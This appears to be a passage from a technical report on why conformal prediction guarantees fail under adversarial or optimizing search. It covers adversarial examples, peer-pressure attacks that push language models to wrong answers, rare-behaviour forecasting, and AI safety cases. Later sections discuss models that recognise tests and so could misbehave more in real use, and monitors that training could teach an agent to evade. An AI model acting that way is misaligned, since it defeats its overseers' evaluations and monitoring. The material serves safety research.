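Long-run methods allow for an adversary who picks every case. The other three views each rely on something that rules out the worst case, such as a smooth world, a known selection rule or a cap on the agent's behaviour. How much the clinic needs any of these depends on how easily a search finds inputs where its prediction sets are wrong. Most of the experiments below concern adversaries, which search for errors directly, whereas an optimizer searches for a high score and finds errors as a side effect.

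### Why a small error region can be close to everything

An image classifier can label almost every photograph correctly and still fail on an adversarial example, a copy that differs too little for a person to notice. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built an artificial problem to see whether geometry alone could explain such failures. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A neural network has to tell which sphere a point is on.

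After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A search then started from random points on the inner sphere and moved along it in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's loss. It found errors, on average only 0.18 from where it started. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The bound of Nα for choosing among N candidates does not apply to a search that follows the slope of the loss, because such a search constructs its own candidate instead of drawing candidates from the calibration distribution. Twenty million draws from that distribution found no input where coverage fails.

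The shape of a high-dimensional sphere explains this. Whichever direction we call north on a unit sphere in n dimensions, a random point's height above the equator is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n. In 500 dimensions, about 95% of the surface therefore lies within 5 degrees of the equator. A polar cap containing 1% of the surface starts 79 degrees from the equator in three dimensions, but only 6 degrees from it in 500.

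Among error regions of a given size, a cap is the farthest from a random point on average. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With 500 dimensions and 1% errors, this limit is 0.10. Cutting errors to one in a million only raises it to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues found that networks of three different designs all came close to this limit, but one of them learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited data, which left no errors to find.

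*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to any space with concentration of measure, where every region containing at least half of the probability is close to nearly all the rest. The theorem holds for any kind of bad event, so the error region could consist of inputs whose prediction sets omit the correct label. The short proof starts by assuming that less than 5% of inputs are farther than a distance b from any region containing half of them, and that the error region contains 5%.

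1. Suppose at most half of all inputs were within b of the error region. The remaining inputs would then make up at least half.
2. Less than 5% of inputs would be farther than b from those remaining ones, so part of the error region would have to be within b of one of them.
3. But the remaining inputs are by definition farther than b from the error region. So more than half of all inputs must be within b of it, and a second expansion reaches nearly all of them.

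An older inequality bounds how many changes an adversary needs when inputs have n independent features. If the error region has probability p, then changing at most b features is enough to move all but a fraction e^(−b²/n)/p of inputs into it. With 10,000 features and p = 5%, an adversary can move 99% of inputs into the error region by changing at most 276 features. If the clinic cuts p to 0.05%, the level that protects a choice among 100 candidates, errors become 100 times rarer, but 350 changes are enough, only 27% more.

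These results show that nearby failures exist, but an attacker also has to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that finding them is computationally feasible if the error probability isn't negligible.

### Whether real data have this geometry

The pixels of a photograph aren't independent, and images fill very little of the space of possible pixel values. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) measured how vulnerable geometry alone makes classifiers to small pixel changes, using standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they found a region containing 5.2% of images. Adding every image that could reach the region when each pixel value changed by up to 8/255 of its range, a common limit in such tests, raised the share only to 6.3%.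 If a classifier made all its errors in that region, an attacker limited to such changes could make it fail on at most 6.3% of images, but nobody knows whether a learning algorithm could produce one.

Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap for handwritten digits, where the errors of real networks are much closer to the images than geometry requires. They constructed a region that contained 1% of the images and was an average distance of 6.59 from an image. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3.

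Part of the gap may come from where classifiers make their errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) considers only error regions whose images have labels about as uncertain as those of the images leading classifiers get wrong. In every setting tested, this restriction lowered the upper limit on robustness for CIFAR-10 below the roughly 90% that concentration alone implies.

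Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class keeps nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They call this property concentration too, although it is almost the opposite of concentration of measure. If every class has this property and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist, because it can give each region's label to everything nearby. The theorem doesn't provide a way to learn that classifier.

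The most recent evidence complicates both accounts. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, compared the same images at different resolutions. They restate a bound by Shafahi and colleagues for a class of images whose density never exceeds U, when pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the classifier assigns that class less than half of the space. The share of the class that the classifier gets wrong, or that lies within distance ε of a different label, is at least

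1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

If images were spread evenly, U would be 1 and the bound would be 99.3% at ε = 1. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that distance is a change of 0.0026 per value, less than one of the usual 256 brightness levels. But if each value in the class covers only half of its range, U is 2ⁿ, and the bound gives no information until the change reaches about 0.47 per value, which would ruin the picture.

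Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy an exponentially shrinking share of the space as resolution rises, so the theorem's assumption fails. Attacks still became easier at higher resolution, both for standard networks and for ones designed to be robust. Forcing the classifier to give one particular wrong label required only slightly larger changes than forcing any wrong label, and the extra change needed also shrank with resolution. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the data's geometry or the way neural networks are built. For the clinic, the cause matters less than the fact that a directed search in many dimensions tends to find errors close by.

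### How close an optimizer comes to being an adversary

All these attacks search for errors. A program that searches for a high forecast moves partly towards a better true value and partly towards a larger error. A simple model shows how the balance between the two depends on the number of dimensions.

Suppose a program adjusts a design with one measurement that affects its true value and n that don't. Among past designs, the measurements are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The true value rises by 1 per unit of the measurement that matters. The model gets this slope right but wrongly gives each of the others a slope of 0.1 or −0.1. Its errors on past designs have a standard deviation of 0.1√n, so without other noise a 95% range extends 0.196√n on either side of the prediction. Each search starts from a design that the model gets exactly right and moves in a straight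 line until the true value leaves the range.

| Irrelevant measurements (n) | Distance an adversary must move | Distance an optimizer must move | Typical distance between two past designs | Share of the optimizer's predicted gain that is error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 14 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 141 | 99% |

With ten irrelevant measurements, the optimizer must move farther than the usual distance between designs before the prediction range fails. With 10,000, it does almost exactly what an adversary would do, without anyone intending harm. Real models may do better, because statisticians can shrink small, doubtful slopes. The bound of Nα still applies to a program that picks from a fixed register, because it can't move freely.

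There is less evidence from actual optimizers, but it supports the same conclusion in two cases that didn't involve an adversary. In the drug-discovery data that Jin and Ren cite, prediction sets failed far too often for promising compounds. In Prinster and colleagues' sequence-design experiment, most designs became infeasible without control.

### Peer pressure on language models

Coverage can also fail when the question stays the same but the context around it changes. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They calibrated the prediction sets on the probabilities each model gave when answering alone. Each model then saw the same questions with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

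Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9% at α = 0.10, averaged over three runs, and from 95% to about 86% at α = 0.05. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, coverage at α = 0.10 was 69.8%. Coverage rose above the target when the other models disagreed or were unanimously right, so the loss came from the other models being unanimously wrong, not from the conversation itself.

Reweighting the calibration data doesn't restore coverage, because the questions are the same as before and so every weight is 1. Counting the conversation as part of the input doesn't help either. Hu and Su point out that the attacker can change the conversation after seeing any estimate the defender makes, so there is no fixed distribution to reweight towards.

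Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor, whose overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. Coverage fell further, from 87.3% to 47.4%, on the tenth of questions where the predictor's confidence in the correct answer was only just above the threshold for including it. An attacker would need the answer key to identify exactly those questions, but cruder methods worked nearly as well.

| Tenth of questions that the attacker targets | Loss of coverage on those questions |
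|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 14.3 points |
| Ranked by an outside model | 36.4 points |
| Largest prediction sets | 37.9 points |
| Lowest confidence reported by the system | 40.2 points |

Before any pressure, coverage was 92.2% on the tenth of questions with the lowest reported confidence, so selecting them did not by itself lower coverage. Pressure lowered coverage by 14 percentage points on random questions and by 40 on the selected ones. Applying pressure only to the selected tenth lowered overall coverage from 90.1% to 86.0%, a drop that someone monitoring the average might overlook.

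The failure can also affect decisions. Hu and Su tested a safety rule under which a system acts alone when the prediction set contains a single answer and otherwise refers the question to a person. When pressure changed the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. The figure was 71.4% for the largest model tested, which has 32 billion parameters. That model also had the highest confidence before it was shown any peers.

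Calibrating each model separately still left coverage between 61% and 74% for three of the four models, while the fourth held at 90%. Calibrating on answers given under pressure raised coverage to 90.0% overall and 83.9% in the vulnerable group. But the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The rule acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% for the original system without pressure. The defender would also have to know which questions the attacker will target.

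Hu and Su studied an adversary who controls what a model reads. They worked in a laboratory, not on a deployed system, and used models well below the 2026 frontier. Models could also agree unanimously on a wrong answer without an attacker, for instance if they had learned the same mistake, but the experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

### Sets that allow for bounded changes

The clinic can build prediction sets that stay valid when an adversary alters the input by up to a fixed distance r. Suppose such a change can raise any label's score by at most Δ. The clinic computes q̂ as usual, then includes every label with a score of at most q̂ + Δ. The true label scores at most q̂ on the original input with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, it scores at most q̂ + Δ on the altered input. The set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, however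 the adversary searches for a change within r.

For a large neural network, a useful Δ is hard to find. Randomized smoothing, which Pal and colleagues compare with their own method, provides one by averaging the model's output over many copies of the input with added normal noise. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input a distance r changes the normal quantile of the average score by at most r/σ.

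The table shows the price when the score is one minus the label's probability and the ordinary threshold is 0.9.

| Size of change allowed (r/σ) | Lowest average probability that keeps a label in the set | Most labels the set could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 26 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 88 |
| 2 | 0.05% | about 1,900 |

The real sets may be much smaller than these maximums if the model is confident. Adding more noise reduces r/σ, but it also blurs the input, so the model becomes less accurate and q̂ rises.

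Concentration of measure limits what any such method can achieve. With 10,000 independent features, keeping 95% coverage against every change of up to 400 features requires the sets to miss on at most about one in 8 million ordinary inputs. Robust sets don't help against peer pressure, because the attacker doesn't change the question. They offer little protection against an optimizer, because its search need not stay within r of an ordinary input.

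### Measuring and forecasting failures

If the clinic could find the inputs where coverage fails before an optimizer does, it might not need to guard against every possible search. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on test patients to predict, from a patient's profile, whether the prediction set contains the outcome. If coverage is 95% at every input, no classifier can beat a constant forecast of 95%, so one that does beat it on fresh data has found a violation.

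In the clinic where ranges are right for 99% of older patients and none of the under-25s, a classifier that learns to use age would predict much better than a forecast that always gives the target rate. Its advantage estimates the average absolute or squared gap between coverage and target, depending on how the forecasts are scored. Apart from sampling error, an imperfect classifier can only understate the gap. Braun and colleagues report that modern classifiers detect violations far more reliably than the usual method of comparing coverage across preset groups. Another existing method searches for the slice of the population with the worst coverage, but it exaggerates violations when data are scarce because the slice that looks worst is partly there by bad luck, as in the optimizer's curse.

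The new measure is still an average, so rare failures barely change it. If coverage were zero for one patient in 10,000, this would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the average gap, but a long search could still find such patients.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses rarity by extrapolating from a small test to a much larger number of queries.

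1. Draw queries from the distribution expected in use. For each one, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each p to the score −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the worst of n queries.

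Suppose the fitted line gives p = 0.0045% for the worst of 100 queries and 0.09% for the worst of 1,000. Then −log p falls from 10 to 7, and it falls by another 30% with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is 0.7% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 9% for the worst of a million.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the queries. The method also forecast fairly accurately how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

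These forecasts suit an optimizer that draws many candidates at random and keeps one, since they estimate how bad the worst candidate is likely to be. They don't cover an adversary who adjusts each query after seeing the last answer. Jones and colleagues tested only non-adaptive queries and assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The straight line is also an assumption. If a very rare query contains a trigger unlike anything else, the ten highest scores from a small test probably won't reflect it.

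The clinic couldn't easily copy the method. A language model can answer the same query thousands of times, which makes p measurable even when it is small. Each patient responds to a first dose only once, so the clinic can't estimate that patient's probability of miscoverage without assuming that other patients are similar.

Testers can also measure vulnerability to a known kind of pressure. Hu and Su found that models that more often abandoned their own answers under peer pressure tended to have lower coverage under that pressure, with rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.71 in two sets of six models. When the abandonment rate was measured on one type of task and coverage on another, the median correlation was −0.49. A model's confidence when answering alone predicted its coverage under pressure poorly.

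The remaining option is to search for failures before deployment. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. Finding very rare failures is much less of a concern if the deployed system will itself search hard, because rare inputs are the ones whose probability it can increase by the largest factor. But the search before deployment can still miss failures. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated their sphere experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors, and they note that this doesn't show there were none.

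## Whether an average over actions can support a claim about one action

The clinic may have a true guarantee about its average error no matter how easily a search finds failures. How much the guarantee helps someone about to take one action depends on what it averages over.

| Guarantee | What it averages over | What the clinic must know | What happens as search grows stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
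| Marginal coverage | Calibration data and patients | New patients arrive as the calibration patients did | Miscoverage can grow in proportion to the number of candidates |
| Coverage in every group above a certain size | Calibration data and patients in the group | New patients arrive as the calibration patients did | Protection weakens once the search can pick out smaller groups |
| Coverage from an assumption about the world | Calibration data | The assumption is true | Nothing, unless the search finds a case where the assumption fails |
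| Selection-conditional coverage | Calibration data and selected patients | The selection rule, which the clinic can rerun | Coverage holds, but finite ranges need more data |
| Action-conditional coverage | Calibration data and patients who get the same action | A finite list of actions | Coverage holds, but longer lists of actions need more data |
| Conformal policy control | Calibration data, patients and the program's own random choices | A safe reference policy and the probability of each action | Risk stays limited, but the cap blocks more of what the search proposes |
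| Long-run error bound | Successive cases | Each outcome, soon after the action | The error count holds, but the errors can fall on the worst cases |

### Three ways to harm 5% of patients

Suppose a program harms 5% of patients on average. That figure fits three very different situations.

1. In 19 clinics out of 20, the calibration data lead to a program that harms nobody. In the remaining clinic, they lead to one that harms everybody.
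2. In every clinic, the program harms the same 5% of patients and nobody else.
3. The program draws each patient's dose at random, and the harmful dose comes up 5% of the time.

The 5% is an average over calibration samples in the first situation, over inputs in the second, and over the policy's own random choices in the third.

Treating many patients averages out the risk in only two of the three situations. If the clinic treats 10,000 people, the program harms about 500 of them in the second and third situations. In the first, it harms either nobody or all 10,000, because every patient depends on the same calibration data.

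In the third situation, the patient's risk is 5% only until the program draws a dose. If it draws the harmful one, the risk becomes 100%. A cap on how often a program may take an action therefore doesn't show whether the action is safe when the program takes it.

### Coverage for most calibration samples

The clinic can largely remove the average over calibration samples. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, study a stronger guarantee, which limits miscoverage for all but a small fraction ρ of calibration samples. Split conformal prediction has this property, as Vovk proved in 2012. With n calibration patients, at least a fraction 1 − ρ of samples give ranges whose miscoverage is at most

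α + √(log(1/ρ)/(2n)).

Once the model is fixed, its errors on the calibration patients are independent draws, so their 95th percentile gets close to the whole population's as n grows. With 1,000 calibration patients and α and ρ both at 0.05, the formula gives 8.9%, which is conservative because the exact distribution (without ties) gives 6.2%. A clinic that wants to be 95% confident of missing at most 5% of patients can run the method at a miscoverage rate of 3.9%.

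Other methods have weaker guarantees. CV+ splits the data into several parts and measures the errors in each part with a model fitted to the rest. Bian and Barber prove that its miscoverage is at most about 2α for most samples if each part is large, although in practice its miscoverage is usually close to α.

Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, which refits the model once for each patient with that patient left out, cannot offer such a guarantee without further assumptions. For any population in which no single input value has positive probability, some fitting algorithm makes these methods fail almost completely on nearly a fraction α of samples. With a million records and α = 0.05, the theorem implies that, with such an algorithm, at least 2.8% of samples give ranges that are wrong for practically every new patient.

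The algorithm in the proof for full conformal prediction gives every patient profile a position on a clock face. It makes an absurd forecast for a patient if the other patients' positions add up to a time within a particular 5% of the face. In about 5% of samples, the calibration patients' positions add up to a time in that part, so every new patient gets an absurd forecast. For a calibration patient, the sum includes the new patient's position and leaves out their own, so most calibration patients get sensible forecasts. Their errors are therefore small, so the new patient gets a narrow range around an absurd value.

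Nobody would choose this algorithm, but Bian and Barber also found in experiments that coverage can vary widely between samples when the fitted model is unstable, meaning that small changes in the data greatly change the model.

Even the stronger guarantee averages over inputs, so it would not help the under-25s in the earlier clinic example, whose ranges are always wrong.

### When the average is the right quantity

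Prinster and colleagues argue that an average over contexts and calibration data is the natural guarantee for deciding whether to deploy a policy, because that decision depends on whether the policy is safe across a population. They accept that the average is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular context.

The argument is strong when there are many cases and each error is small compared with the total. A health service choosing between a program that harms 300 of 10,000 patients and one that harms 500 has good reason to prefer the first, even if nobody can say which patients either would harm. The average is also the best available estimate of an individual patient's risk if the doctor knows nothing that sets that patient apart from the others.

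A deployer should still want a guarantee that holds for most calibration samples, because the calibration data are the only source of randomness that repetition doesn't average out. In an experiment on medical questions, Prinster and colleagues compared their method with Learn Then Test, which does control risk with high probability. Learn Then Test was more cautious, which they attribute to its stronger guarantee.

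### One act and many comparison classes

A decision about one patient is harder to support. Simeone shows that a treatment's utility certificate holds with 95% probability for that patient if the prediction set covers the illness with that probability given what the doctor has observed. Marginal coverage doesn't ensure coverage given those observations.

The doctor could look for a more relevant average, but every patient belongs to many groups. Suppose the clinic's ranges are right for 95% of all patients, 97% of smokers, 88% of the under-30s and 60% of patients with a forecast in the top 1%. A 28-year-old smoker with a forecast in the top 1% belongs to all four groups, and the four figures are all correct but support different decisions. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

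A narrower group is usually more relevant, but it contains fewer records. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient produce about a million possible profiles, and giving each profile a finite 95% prediction range takes at least 20 million records. If profiles never repeat, the narrowest group is the patient alone, and the impossibility theorems rule out a useful distribution-free guarantee for that group.

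An average over actions can also hide a few disastrous actions among many harmless ones. Action-conditional coverage prevents this only when the same actions recur often enough to provide sufficient data on each one.

Defenders of averages can fairly reply that every probability for a single event comes from some comparison class, so it is unreasonable to demand the "true" probability for one act. But then someone has to justify the choice of class. A poor choice does little harm when errors are reversible, because the next few hundred cases will reveal it, but an irreversible act leaves no chance to find the mistake and recover.

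This also requires a lot of evidence. Suppose an operator will let an agent take 1,000 irreversible actions and accepts a 1% chance that at least one goes wrong. Limiting each action's risk to one in 100,000 is enough. To establish that limit with 95% confidence from experience alone, the operator needs about 300,000 independent, comparable actions with no failures. If an optimizer chose its action because it scored higher than anything tried before, there may be no comparable actions.

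### Why coverage is not a belief

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) argues that valid coverage doesn't supply the kind of beliefs that decisions require. If so, a valid prediction set can't be used as a summary of what to believe about the patient when making a decision. The paper accepts that conformal prediction delivers the coverage it promises, but objects to treating its output as a probability distribution over outcomes.

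One problem is that a patient's prediction set depends on who else attends the clinic, which shouldn't affect a belief about how that patient will respond. In an example from Datta and colleagues, the model's forecasts are perfect and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 + x, where x runs from 0 to 1. Suppose x is a patient's frailty and the noise is measured in mmHg. If every level of frailty is equally common, 95% ranges extend about 3.05 mmHg on either side of the forecast. If frailty instead follows the paper's alternative distribution, in which most patients are fairly robust, the ranges extend only about 2.56 mmHg. Coverage for the frailest patient then falls from 87% to 80%, although nothing about that patient has changed.

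A second problem arises when someone keeps using the rank argument after looking at the data. If two patients' errors are exchangeable and there are no ties, then before anyone sees either error, the second is equally likely to be larger or smaller than the first. Once the first error is known, those chances can't still be equal for every value it could have taken.

Suppose that, for any threshold, the second error were the larger one in half of the pairs whose first error exceeds it. With a threshold of 10 mmHg, both errors exceed 10 in that half. By symmetry, the second error is also the larger one in half of all pairs in which both errors exceed 10. Pairs in which both errors exceed 10 would therefore be as common as pairs in which the first does, so the second error would exceed 10 whenever the first did. The same would hold at every other threshold, so the two errors would always be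 equal.

Datta and colleagues use Lane and Sudderth's 1975 theorem to show that if someone turns ranks into betting odds at every sample size, some collection of bets guarantees them a loss. Each of those bets is favourable by that person's own odds once some further fact is known. This result doesn't apply to someone who uses the sets only for their coverage.

The third problem is that prediction sets discard information about probabilities. Suppose two patients have the same prediction set, {healthy, pneumonia}, but one is 94% likely to be healthy and the other is 94% likely to have pneumonia. With the utilities in the earlier treatment table, sending the first patient home has an average utility of 9.4, and giving antibiotics has 7.1. For the second patient, the figures are 0.6 and 8.9. The best treatment on average differs, but a rule that uses only the set must treat both patients alike.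 Prediction sets are enough for maximizing a guaranteed utility, but as Simeone explains, maximizing average utility requires the probabilities.

Datta and colleagues recommend representing beliefs with an explicit probability model and using conformal prediction as a final check. The model must then be justified, which conformal prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. They also say that their results show what can go wrong, not how often or how badly. These problems may never matter for a clinic that only wants to withhold unreliable forecasts from a steady stream of patients, but they matter more for an agent that updates its plans on each new observation and searches over actions at every step.

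### Whether tests resemble real use

Developers of advanced AI systems mostly calibrate on tests. An average over test cases is evidence about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both, and a system that can tell tests from real use may behave differently.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 language models which kind each one was. They report each model's AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest scored highest.

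With such scores, a model could misbehave much more often in real use than in tests. Suppose its impressions of how much a case looks like a test are normally distributed, with equal spread for tests and real cases, and it misbehaves exactly when a case looks more real than 99% of tests do. It would then misbehave in 1% of tests, but in about 9% of real cases at an AUROC of 0.76 and about 28% at 0.89. Running more tests would estimate the 1% more precisely but would not reveal the higher rate in real use.

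As with peer pressure, reweighting doesn't solve this. If the input includes the clues that reveal a test, some inputs from real use may never occur in tests. If it excludes them, the same input leads to different outcomes in tests and in real use.

Nobody has shown that a deployed model follows the strategy in the calculation. Li and colleagues measured how well models can detect tests when asked, not whether they check unprompted or act on the answer. The scores also partly reflect writing style. Among real transcripts, the model that wrote the transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it looked.

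The evidence on models' unprompted awareness of being tested is mixed. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its environments hardly ever mentioned being tested, but warns that this is only a lower limit, since a model can notice a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple classifier could use it to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model.

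There is also evidence that awareness affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which models' safety-relevant behaviour changed after researchers altered the internal signals associated with being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator who declined to say whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

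Building tests from real conversations may partly help. One technique removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. But Li and colleagues found that the choice of model that wrote the original conversation still made a difference after they replaced several messages. Long-run methods avoid the problem by learning from real use, but they can do so only after the system has acted.

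### Statistical bounds in safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

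A statistical bound could be one premise in such an argument if the argument also defends what the bound averages over. The September guidelines address part of this by asking developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This tracking would show when test results are becoming less representative, although a threshold on what models say would miss awareness that they don't express.

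The guidelines also recommend live monitoring with high recall, so that the monitor catches a large share of misaligned actions, and an automatic pause when it raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the misaligned actions in a test set. If an agent misbehaves in ways that resemble that set and the run pauses at the first alarm, its first misaligned action has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor. But if the agent's training has favoured actions that the monitor misses, the 99% is weak evidence that the monitor will catch the next misaligned action.

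Deciding to start a training run is also a single act. Suppose a developer has completed ten runs and could treat the next as exchangeable with them. By the rank argument, ignoring ties, the chance that the next run's worst incident is more serious than any in the previous ten is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Lowering that to 0.1% would take 999 earlier runs. Even the 9% depends on the next run resembling the previous ones, and OpenAI gives a reason to doubt that it will, saying that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard for AI safety cases to be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.
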